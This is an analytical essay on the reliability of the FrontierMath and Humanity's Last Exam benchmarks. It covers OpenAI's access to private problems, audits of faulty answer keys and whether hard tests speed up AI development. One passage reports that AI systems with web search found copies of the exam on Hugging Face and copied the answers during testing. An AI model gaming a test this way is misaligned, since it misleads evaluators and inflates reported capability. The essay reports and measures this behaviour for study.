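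The answer to Romer has two weaknesses. First, if the withheld Tier 4 problems are much easier than the visible ones, that could hide an advantage from access. Second, OpenAI's computers have processed the withheld questions, because Epoch AI's staff entered them into ChatGPT by hand when they tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. To exploit this, OpenAI would have had to find the questions among its users' conversations and get them solved, which would be far more deliberate than misusing a file it already owned.

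Romer also disagreed with Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who had defended the o3 score by writing that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about its internal results. Romer thought Glazer was applying the rules of academic life, where someone caught faking a result loses their career. He argued that in a market where the winner takes almost everything, a false claim only has to last until the company has an unbeatable lead, because customers will have nowhere else to go by the time the truth comes out. He concluded that OpenAI and Epoch AI "certainly are not going to let him do an independent assessment of o3".

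He was wrong about that. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI published its own o3 results less than three months later. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI tried to stop the release.

But Glazer had promised to test o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen, not just to re-run the test. Romer had pointed out that this was impossible under the terms Epoch AI disclosed a few days later, because OpenAI would receive the questions. In April, OpenAI had the questions for all 290 problems that Epoch AI used. Romer correctly predicted that the test Glazer had described would not take place, though he was wrong that there would be no independent test at all. His argument about incentives is harder to judge, since the correction came late mainly because o3 was not yet public.

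### Models from developers without access

A better control would be to split other developers' results the same way. Google, Anthropic and xAI have only the 12 public problems, so any gap between their models' scores on the two sets must come from something other than access. Suppose a Google model solves 47% of the visible problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of the withheld ones. That nine-point gap would suggest that the visible problems are easier, and would leave about one point of GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point gap to explain. If the Google model instead solved 44% of each set, GPT-5.4 Pro's whole gap would need an explanation other than difficulty.

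This method would also reduce the effect of luck, because strong models tend to solve the same problems. An unusually easy problem in the withheld set would raise both companies' scores on that set, so its effect on the comparison would largely cancel out.

Epoch AI has most of what it needs to compare other companies' models on the problems OpenAI could see and the ones withheld from it. In October 2025 its staff entered all 350 problems, including the public ones, into Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by hand. It has also run models from xAI and Anthropic. It published their scores for whole tiers, but apparently never published separate scores on the visible and withheld problems for any model that wasn't OpenAI's. Outsiders can't calculate these scores because they don't know which problems each model solved. Publishing them would take four numbers per model and reveal nothing about the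 problems.

Until then, whole-tier scores offer a rougher comparison. Epoch AI gave Deep Think 29% on Tiers 1–3, and its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported the same score for a typical single run of GPT-5. The two tests differed. Deep Think could search the web, and Epoch AI accepted eight of its answers despite formatting mistakes that would normally have lost it the points. Without those eight, it would have scored about 26%. On Tier 4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%, equal to the record that GPT-5.2 Pro broke in January 2026.

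Anthropic's models then overtook OpenAI's for a time. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put GPT-5.5 at about 75% on Tier 4, with both models running on Epoch AI's standard scaffold at maximum effort. So a developer with none of the private problems could beat the one that had more than half of them. This makes a very large advantage from access unlikely, though access may still have helped OpenAI if Fable 5 was a much stronger model.

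A model that had memorized OpenAI's solutions should have solved many problems that no other model could. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups and found that 140 of the 165 had been solved in at least two groups. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 134 problems, only one of which had not been solved before. This evidence against memorization is limited because several of the other groups also consisted of OpenAI models, which could have had the same advantage.

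ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web, was the exception. It solved 14 problems that no other group solved, in 16 runs that OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. Epoch AI attributed this to web search, which helps with problems that depend on obscure results. It described ChatGPT Agent as the only system in the comparison with web search, but by its own account Deep Think, which had only one run, also had web search. Checking how many of the 14 problems were visible would reveal little, because about four-fifths of all the problems are visible, and all 14 would be visible by chance about one time in eighteen.

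The benchmark's wrong answers might provide a sharper test of whether an OpenAI model learned from the old answer key. FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by accident. If an OpenAI model repeatedly gave the key's wrong answers and other developers' models did not, that would be strong evidence that it had learned from the key. A few matches would be weak evidence, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's writer. Epoch AI could look for these matches in its old logs, but does not seem to have published such a check.

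None of these checks would catch a developer that used FrontierMath to choose between training methods, because a better training method would raise its scores on both sets.

### Contamination of Humanity's Last Exam

Less is known about contamination of Humanity's Last Exam, although its public answers make it more vulnerable to it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have apparently not published separate scores on the public and private questions for any named model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the exam models have memorized.

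If the organizers published both scores, they would have the same problem as Epoch AI, because the private questions might be harder or easier than the public ones. They could use older models as a control. Grok 2 came out before the exam, so its developer could not have trained it on the published answers, and the organizers did not use it to filter the questions. Any gap between its public and private scores would reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. But Grok 2 answers only about 3% of the questions correctly, which is too few to measure that difference well, so the stronger models from before the exam's release would be more useful.

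Contamination can also happen during a test, when a model finds the answers online. Ziwen Han, who co-led Humanity's Last Exam for Scale AI, and three colleagues measured this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They examined the logs of AI systems with web search on that exam and two other benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the systems found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face. The systems' reasoning often included a statement that they had found the question and its answer.

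When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on a whole test by less than half a point. Grok 4 gained 13 points from tools at its launch, so copying from Hugging Face probably explains little of the difference between scores with and without tools.

The true effect could be larger, because blocking one site doesn't remove copies of the questions elsewhere, and Han and colleagues found signs that Hugging Face was not the only source. Later models also search more persistently than those of 2025. A developer can reduce the problem by blocking sites known to carry the answers and checking the logs for copied answers, but readers can rely on this only if the developer publishes what it blocked.

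FrontierMath is better protected against this because its private problems and answers are not online. Searching can still make a problem easier than its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis found that it had apparently skipped much of the work by using a 2011 preprint the problem's author hadn't known about. Epoch AI allows models to look up mathematical papers, so the solution counted, and it didn't depend on OpenAI's access to the benchmark.

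## Audits of the answer keys

Errors in a benchmark's answer key usually lower scores, whereas leaks raise them, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the key is wrong. Auditors estimate that from about 15% to more than 40% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are faulty, depending on the subject and the method. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026.

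### FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, or about 93, with a margin of 3.7 percentage points either way. Research supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

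One question is about how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable once punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, based on a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the standard as applying that limit only to vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampule immediately. FutureHouse also found a slide presentation that could have caused the mistake, and noted that AI research tools often repeat this mistake, which the answer key would mark as correct.

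Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published figures for Earth's noble gases leave it out. The answer is defensible if the question is meant as a trick, but a chemist who answered radon would have understood the subject just as well.

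The 29% may be inaccurate, because a paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong and the margin of error doesn't cover consistent mistakes by Crow. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent was useful. The audit covered only 13% of the exam, so it gives no error rate for mathematics or history. Others can examine FutureHouse's judgments, though, because it released a smaller, vetted set of questions, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

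The exam's organizers responded by running their own review and revising their paper. Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset, and with 15.4% overall. They attributed much of the gap with FutureHouse's estimate to method, because their rate for the subset rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They also argued that such disagreement was normal for expert-level tests, and pointed out that doctors often disagree about complex cases.

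The point about method is fair, but most of the problem remains even at the reply's rate of 15.4%, which would mean about 385 doubtful questions in the public exam. The comparison with doctors doesn't help much either. The contest rules required an answer that other experts would accept, so a question that divides specialists should have failed that requirement even if its official answer is right.

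Older benchmarks had fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centric AI model, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3% on average across ten standard test sets and about 6.5% for MMLU. It also notes that the makers of Terminal-Bench, a newer test, revised 28 of its 89 tasks. Hard tests may be more error-prone, as the organizers suggested.

### How the difficulty filter selects mistakes

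FutureHouse blamed the filter that kept exact-answer questions only if every model's answer differed from the official one. A model's answer can differ because the question is too hard for it, or because the model is right and the official answer is wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and get the answer wrong on 50 of them. The models solve 85% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes those and leaves about 142. The models rarely match the 50 wrong answers, so nearly all of those questions remain. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to 26%. About 19% of the questions pass the filter, which happens to be close to the real contest's 13,000 out of 70,000 attempts. In the real contest, question writers also had more chances to introduce ambiguity when they reworked a question until every model failed.

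Human reviewers could have caught these mistakes afterwards, but the five-minute rule for checking solutions exempted many of the long ones, which are more likely to be wrong because they have more steps where an error can occur.

The problem grows as models improve. If the models in the example solved 98% of the sound questions, only 19 sound ones would remain alongside the 50 mistakes, and 72% of the resulting test would be wrong. Anyone who used 2026 models to filter a new exam this way would need to check it much more carefully than the organizers did in 2024.

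### Later checks of the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public HLE questions. They work at Alibaba, whose own Qwen models are evaluated on the test. Outside experts and several AI models reviewed each question, and Alibaba's experts made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

Many revisions fixed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so these numbers don't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Zhai and colleagues' results imply that about 26% of the questions without images had a change to the question or the answer, because the gain on the whole test was typically about 26% of the gain on the changed questions alone.

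Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The solver must say how often the second model should accept if both models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips do the two models' calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value, but an engineer who had run the test could reasonably prefer the original answer.

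The table shows accuracy on questions without images, before and after the revision.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
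| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model scored higher on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, scored 43% on them and 29% overall. The filter would produce this result if these questions had entered the exam because their answers were wrong, not because they were especially hard. Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to help find the right answers, which could also explain the higher scores if it tilted the new key toward answers that models tend to give. The table shows no sign that they favored their own company's model, Qwen3-Max, which gained slightly less than the average model.

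The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the changed questions. Many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right.

In September 2026, a Yale-led team found even more errors in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 physics questions without images. The model failed 98 of them every time. Physics doctoral students examined these failures and blamed the question or its official answer in 86 cases, the automatic grader in four and the model in eight.

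One of the 86 questions is about the angles at which two observers see four stars. The solver has to find the ratio of two quantities, each equal to 1 minus a cosine. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the official answer is −√2. The question's writer derived the correct formula but then made an arithmetic mistake. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 questions the model failed and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one reviewer attributed the failure to the question and the other to the model. A third review settled each case. Even if the model was wrong in all 13, at least 73 of the 98 failures would still be due to errors in the exam, provided the other judgments were right. But the reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which may have influenced them.

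Ansari and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but the second figure covers only the 116 questions left after they removed the faulty ones. The model's original score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202, and 96 out of 116 would be 82%, so removing questions that the model had failed is enough to explain the whole increase. The important result is that the experts found 86 of the 202 questions (43%) faulty. That is probably a minimum, because they didn't check the questions that the model got right.

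The new score also isn't a fair basis for ranking models. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14, but the team removed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Some questions that only Gemini failed may have been faulty too, and those stayed in. Gemini also had no tools in these tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI did not require models to fail its problems, yet FrontierMath's error rate turned out to be at least as high as most estimates for Humanity's Last Exam. Selecting questions that models fail therefore can't be the only cause of errors. A problem that takes one specialist a day to solve can take another a day to check, and reviewers seldom have that much time. Ansari and colleagues found similar error rates in two other expert-written tests, where they reviewed questions whether or not a model had failed them. They found errors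 in 21 of the 56 problems they checked in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and in 30 of the 50 in a test of condensed matter theory.

Glazer and colleagues reported early signs of FrontierMath's problems in the benchmark's 2024 technical paper. The second review, which found errors in about one problem in twenty, covered a sample of 35 problems, two of which had wrong answers. With so small a sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. The paper also reported six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. The one-in-twenty figure counts only wrong answers, but a missing assumption could also cause a correct solver to be marked wrong. If missing assumptions count as errors, up to 8 of the 35 problems (23%) were faulty.

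On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released version 2.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

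*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes version 2 as a corrected set after human review. The changelog gives only totals, so it doesn't show how the reviewers confirmed an error or how many flags they rejected. The final count was about 147 problems, not the 117 that the AI-assisted review had suggested. Reviewers may have found errors that the AI missed, or they may have included less serious ones.

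Later results suggest that most of the corrected answers in Tier 4 are right. GPT-6 Astra matched 40 of the 41 that Epoch AI scores, which would be very unlikely if many were still wrong. OpenAI has some of those answers, but Anthropic has none, and its Claude Fable 5 still matched 88%. This evidence would be weaker if the reviewers had relied on models' answers to correct the key, because that alone would produce some agreement.

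OpenAI may have paid for the audit. Epoch AI lists the company as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. The name and year fit the work on version 2, but this could be a separate project, since the entry doesn't describe what the audit covered. Coefficient Giving's $70,000 grant for improvements to FrontierMath came more than a year earlier and may have paid for different work.

If OpenAI did pay, a developer paid for changes to the key used to grade its own models and its competitors'. That would not be sinister in itself, since OpenAI owns most of the problems and had good reason to want them fixed, but outsiders would want to know whether its staff or models proposed any of the new answers. The immediate results showed no obvious advantage for OpenAI, because Anthropic's Fable 5 led both parts of version 2 at its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

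### What faulty questions do to a score

If a third of a test's questions are unusable, a model that solves 75% of the sound ones scores about 50%, and a perfect model would score 67%. Improvement also looks slower than it is, because a model that goes from solving 75% of the sound questions to 90% gains only 10 points on the whole test instead of 15.

Errors in an answer key lower a weak model's score by only a few points. A model that solves 8% of the sound questions would score a little over 5%, and either score would show that the test is far beyond it. Errors therefore had little effect on the launch scores of the two tests. They mattered more in 2025 and 2026, when a reader might have taken a score of 50% to mean that half the problems were still too hard for AI.

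GPT-5.4 Pro's score shows how large the effect could have been. The model solved 145 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of version 1, or 50%. If 43% of those problems were faulty and it got no credit for any of them, it solved 145 of about 166 sound problems, or 87%. Its true score on the sound problems probably lies between 50% and 87%, because a model can often infer the intended problem from a slightly faulty version.

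The best check would be to compare the same model's scores on both versions. Epoch AI reported that scores were "higher across the board" on version 2 and that rankings were similar, but its announcement didn't give before-and-after scores for any model. Even comparing total scores would mix the effect of correcting some problems with the effect of removing others. Epoch AI could separate these effects by reporting results for the 203 unchanged problems and the 135 corrected ones. A model retested with the same settings should score about the same on the unchanged problems, and any large rise on the corrected ones would be due to the corrections.

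Rankings usually stay the same when an answer key is corrected, because errors lower every model's score by a similar proportion. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table ranked in the same order before and after the revision, except that one tie became a 0.6-point lead. Some gaps changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max by 5 points on the original exam and by 2 on the revised one.

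The errors might also explain part of the odd Tier 4 results, in which OpenAI's models did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. If more of the 19 faulty problems were in that group than in the other, correct answers would have earned fewer points there. Epoch AI could check this by counting the faulty problems in each group.

Most of these audits were better at finding errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. Ansari and colleagues examined only the physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. An AI-assisted review will tend to miss a mistake that the AI shares with the question's writer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer still gets credit. Such errors are unlikely to matter much for FrontierMath, where few wrong answers match the key by accident, but they could matter more for Humanity's Last Exam, where about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice.

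### Secrecy and outside checks

Anyone can download Humanity's Last Exam, so FutureHouse, Alibaba and the Yale-led team were able to audit it and publish their evidence. A reader who knows some trigonometry can confirm, for example, that the official answer about the four stars is wrong.

Outsiders can't do the same for FrontierMath, because they can see only 12 of its problems. Even one of these sample problems is defective, since it has a different answer if a solver takes its wording literally. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and released the corrected version 19 months later. In between, it published scores for dozens of models while outsiders had no way to find out how many of the key's answers were wrong. The exception was OpenAI, which had most of the solutions and could have investigated whenever its models repeatedly disagreed with the key.

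But errors can go unfixed even when an exam is public. More than a year after FutureHouse's audit, the Yale-led team still found 86 faulty physics questions. The outside audits have also produced several corrected versions of the exam, so two developers could both report scores on a "verified" exam but have used different questions. Epoch AI alone controlled FrontierMath's official version and replaced it within about a month of announcing the problem.

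Epoch AI could allow more checking without exposing the test. It could pay independent mathematicians to solve a random sample of version 2 under nondisclosure agreements and publish the error rate they find. It could also publish the 12 problems it removed, which no longer count toward anyone's score, and explain what was wrong with each. It would need OpenAI's permission to do this for the problems that OpenAI owns.

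Another option is to do without an answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. There is no stored answer to leak or get wrong, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean, and a mistake there could let a model prove something easier than the original problem.

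## Do hard tests help developers build stronger models?

A developer can use a test to improve its models without training on the questions. It trains several versions, scores each one and keeps the best. In January 2025 some LessWrong users argued that FrontierMath would help OpenAI in this way and so bring dangerous AI systems closer. Developers do use benchmarks in this way in general, but no published study appears to measure how much FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam sped up AI development.

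### How a test can guide research

Much AI research is trial and error. Researchers might suspect, for example, that a different mix of training data would make a model better at reasoning. To save compute, they first train two small models, one on the current mix and one on the new mix, and give both the same test. If the model trained on the new mix scores higher, they try that mix on a larger model. They can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, to see whether the model is still improving.

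The researchers can't tell which mix is better from a saturated test. They also need automatic grading, because they may have to mark thousands of answers overnight. FrontierMath met both requirements in late 2024.

One LessWrong commenter thought that a developer got most of the benefit from testing many small models. A finished model's score shows how good it is, but comes too late to affect its training. Similarly, a commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* did not object to a private benchmark that Epoch AI ran only on new releases, but thought unlimited access would make "hill climbing a bit easier" for OpenAI. Hill climbing means making repeated small changes and keeping those that raise a score.

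OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems does not rule this out, and comparing scores on visible and withheld problems can't reveal it.

The same post suggested that the solutions could also help OpenAI check a model that judges another model's reasoning. Some AI systems solve a hard problem by exploring several possible next steps while a second model judges which looks most promising. If the judge is wrong, the search follows a useless path. A developer can measure how often this happens by testing the judge on difficult problems with known solutions, and a mathematician's full argument is more useful for this than the final number.

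### What a developer can learn from 300 problems

Suppose a model solves 30% of problems like those in FrontierMath, and its developer is considering 20 changes to the training method. Ten would each raise the model's true success rate by 2 percentage points and ten would each lower it by 2, but nobody knows which are which. Adopting all 20 would achieve nothing, so the developer tests the model with and without each change on 300 problems and keeps the change if the score goes up.

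A 2-point improvement means solving six more problems out of 300, but luck alone typically shifts the gap between two scores by about eleven problems, so the test correctly identifies a change as good or bad only about 70% of the time. The researchers keep about seven of the good changes and three of the bad ones, and the model improves by 8 points even though it never trained on the test problems. An outside evaluator who tested only the finished model could have reported the improvement but could not have helped the researchers choose between the changes.

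The gain depends on how precise the test is.

| Test used to judge each change | Right verdicts | Gain from the 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 20 changes adopted | – | 0 points |
| 300 problems, 43% of them faulty | 64% | 6 points |
| 300 sound problems | 70% | 8 points |
| 300 sound problems, ten runs of each version | 95% | 18 points |
| 2,500 sound problems | 93% | 17 points |

These approximate figures assume that a change helps equally on every problem and that no model gets credit for a faulty problem. In practice, some of the gain would apply only to the problems in the test.

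The second row uses the error rate that Epoch AI found in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. Correcting the answer key in 2026 made the benchmark more informative for the public, but also a better research tool for OpenAI. The last row has as many questions as Humanity's Last Exam, which came out days after the LessWrong discussion. Even with a quarter of its questions faulty, a test of that size would give the right verdict about nine times in ten. Any developer can run the exam, so the acceleration argument applies to it at least as well. However, its answers are public, so a developer has to keep them out of its training data or the scores will partly reflect memorization.

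Noise can also mislead researchers who test too many versions of a model. If 100 versions all have a true success rate of 30%, the best of them will score about 37% on 300 problems by luck, and a researcher who adopts it will have gained nothing. The researcher could catch the mistake by repeating the runs, but ten runs of 300 problems can use up to three billion tokens at Epoch AI's current limit, so rich developers can do this more easily.

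Very hard tests are also poor at comparing weak models. When FrontierMath came out, no leading model solved more than 2% of it. A small model that solved 1% would get about three of the 300 problems right, and doubling its success rate would raise that to about six. In about one comparison in five, the improved model would still tie with or lose to the original by chance. An easier test would have measured the improvement more reliably. So FrontierMath was initially of little use for the small-model experiments that the LessWrong commenter considered most important. That soon changed, because even Epoch AI's lower figure for the small model o3-mini was 11%.

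### Could OpenAI have managed without FrontierMath?

The critics assumed that good tests are much scarcer than good training problems. When a LessWrong reader asked why FrontierMath mattered, given that OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on, one critic answered that difficult, high-quality benchmarks were rarer than training data and more important for progress.

People on the other side of the dispute partly agreed that hard tests help developers. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, who denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o1 or o3, called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that developers benefit greatly from them. Meemi wondered what that value could be besides marketing and guidance for later models. Since a company can advertise a score without owning the test, meemi expected OpenAI to use the problems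 in its research.

That is a reasonable guess, but a developer could also use an accurate test to decide whether a finished model needs stronger safeguards or how much to charge for it. McAleese's denial doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't cover later models.

The other assumption is that OpenAI had no good substitute. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* doubted this, suggesting that OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems as a test or hire mathematicians to write new ones. The post's author thought the first option would work less well. A model may do well on problems from the same source as its training data through habits that don't help elsewhere. But the author conceded that hiring mathematicians would not have taken OpenAI much longer, if they were equally willing to work for it.

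Some of FrontierMath's contributors would not have been willing to write problems for OpenAI. But OpenAI did not need those people, and it could have offered more than the $1,000 per problem that Epoch AI paid. Epoch AI's reputation may have made recruitment faster and cheaper without being essential to it.

The benefit to OpenAI therefore depends on how long it would have taken to get an equivalent test and how much FrontierMath sped up its research in the meantime. If the delay would have been six months, and the test made OpenAI's mathematics research 10% faster, FrontierMath saved it about 18 days. With a delay of one month and a 2% speedup, it saved less than a day. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which numbers are closer to the truth.

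Developers' later spending suggests that a rich company would not have gone without good tests for long. Developers have been buying large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* quotes Jennifer Li, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that all the big AI labs build such environments themselves and also look to outside suppliers for environments and evaluations. It adds that Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them. The highest estimate for the cost of making FrontierMath, $2 million, is 0.2% of $1 billion.

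By March 2026, Fortune (2026) put the global reinforcement learning market at roughly $11.6 billion. It was reporting on Deeptune, a startup that had raised $43 million to simulate the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and others.

This evidence has two limits. Most of the spending came after January 2025, so tests may have been scarcer when the critics were writing. Many of the products also cover office work and programming, and a developer can't use a simulated accounting department to measure a model's progress in number theory.

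Anthropic led on Tier 4 in 2026 without access to the private problems, so a developer could evidently reach the top of the benchmark without using it in research. OpenAI's exclusive access may still have sped up its progress, but it did not give the company a lasting lead.

Smaller developers are less able to pay for substitutes. A university group or a startup can't easily hire dozens of specialists, but it can download 2,500 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam for free. The exam may therefore have helped them more than FrontierMath helped OpenAI. However, speeding up groups well behind the leaders would do less to hasten the arrival of the most capable systems.

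In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that the organization would keep ownership of new benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by offering them to any company for a fee. This would prevent another case of one developer practicing on a test that its competitors never see. It would not address the concern that hard tests speed up AI development, and could make that problem worse, because more developers could then tune their models against the test. To limit both kinds of harm, Epoch AI would have to run the test itself and give no developer the questions.

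### Do gains in mathematics make models more dangerous?

Few people fear a model because it can count the solutions of an equation, so the acceleration argument also depends on whether improvements on FrontierMath carry over to skills such as planning, hacking or AI research.

There is some evidence that an AI model's different abilities rise together. Epoch AI combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one index of general capability. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported that the index predicts models' scores on individual benchmarks well. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in the same review that his colleagues were trying to extend the method behind the index to forecast dangerous capabilities. He called the work promising but was not yet sure they would use it.

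But two abilities can rise together because larger models and more training improve both, even if neither ability improves the other. A developer that chose training methods by how much they raised FrontierMath scores might get a model that was better at mathematics and little else.

Even within mathematics, gains don't always transfer, as o3-mini's failures on school competition problems suggest. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but trailed Anthropic's models on Humanity's Last Exam. Because the exam covers so many subjects, a change that raises a model's score on it is more likely to be a general improvement, but it might only help the model remember more facts.

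Epoch AI's case for FrontierMath also relies on a connection between mathematics and other abilities. Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI built the benchmark to clarify how well AI can solve new and difficult reasoning problems. A mathematics score can help the public judge what else a model can do as long as the abilities tend to rise together. The acceleration argument requires a stronger connection, because tuning on mathematics would make models more dangerous only if improving mathematical ability also improved the others.

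### Is public information worth some acceleration?

One person in the January 2025 discussion explained the acceleration argument in detail but disagreed with its conclusion. They thought FrontierMath probably did more good by informing the world than harm by speeding up development, though they could imagine changing their mind fairly easily.

The commenter also thought that takeoff speed matters more than timelines. Timelines are the dates by which people expect very powerful AI, and takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Someone with this view might prefer that powerful AI arrive in 2030 and develop over ten years rather than arrive in 2032 and develop over six months, because governments would have more time to react. The commenter was unsure how FrontierMath would affect takeoff speed at all.

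A critic agreed that takeoff speed matters more than the arrival date, and that FrontierMath probably had much less effect on takeoff speed. But the critic still cared about the arrival date because every extra month could go to safety research, and saw less than a 15% chance that a better understanding of what is coming justifies giving up some of that time. The critic also said that Epoch AI avoided talking about risks in public, so its readers would get the scores without the other information they needed to act on them.

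That last objection seems weaker than the rest, because a legislator who reads a FrontierMath score can learn about the risks from many other groups, including the Center for AI Safety. The rest of the disagreement is about how much the test sped up AI development and how much it improved people's decisions, and neither side tried to estimate either. By the critic's standard, even a small acceleration was unjustified if nobody outside the developers acted on the scores.

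A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggested a more practical reason for giving developers access. Measuring the most a model can do may take a lot of computation. The commenter estimated that OpenAI spent around $400,000 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which is little to OpenAI but would pay two or three researchers at Epoch AI. If only Epoch AI ran the test, it might underestimate the best models.

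This is a good reason for a developer to pay for the computation, but the developer can do that without having the problems. Epoch AI later evaluated Grok 4 at xAI's expense without giving xAI the private set.

### Evidence of training and tuning toward tests

Little public evidence shows how developers have used these two tests in their research. OpenAI has kept paying for work on FrontierMath, which suggests that it finds the test valuable. During the January 2025 dispute, a LessWrong commenter urged Epoch AI not to give OpenAI an even harder set of problems, since the company might break its promise and train on them if that would speed up its progress. Days later, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had already commissioned such a set, which Epoch AI delivered in 2025 as Tier 4. OpenAI has since paid for a data audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for Open Problems.

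OpenAI would have had less reason to pay for an audit if it had wanted the tests only for advertising, since few customers would notice a better answer key. But it could also have paid for the audit so that its own models would get credit for correct answers. These purchases show that OpenAI wanted accurate tests, but they don't show whether its researchers used the tests to choose between training methods.

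A developer could in principle use the verifier to train a model. It would generate thousands of attempted solutions to a problem, use the verifier to pick out the correct ones, and train the model to produce more like them. This only works if some attempts are correct, and correct attempts will be rare on problems that no mathematician has solved. The method is more practical on easier problems with the same kind of verifier, and any developer can make such problems itself.

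For Humanity's Last Exam, the closest thing to evidence is one LessWrong writer's inference that xAI had trained Grok 4 largely for benchmark results.

Scale AI sells training data for another of its benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of freelance work that it released with the Center for AI Safety in 2025. Its *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* catalog offers developers a set of freelance tasks in areas such as animation, video production and game development. Scale says the set is for training AI agents and for "hillclimbing Scale's RLI". Other products in the catalog share names with well-known benchmarks, including Terminal Bench and Tau 3.

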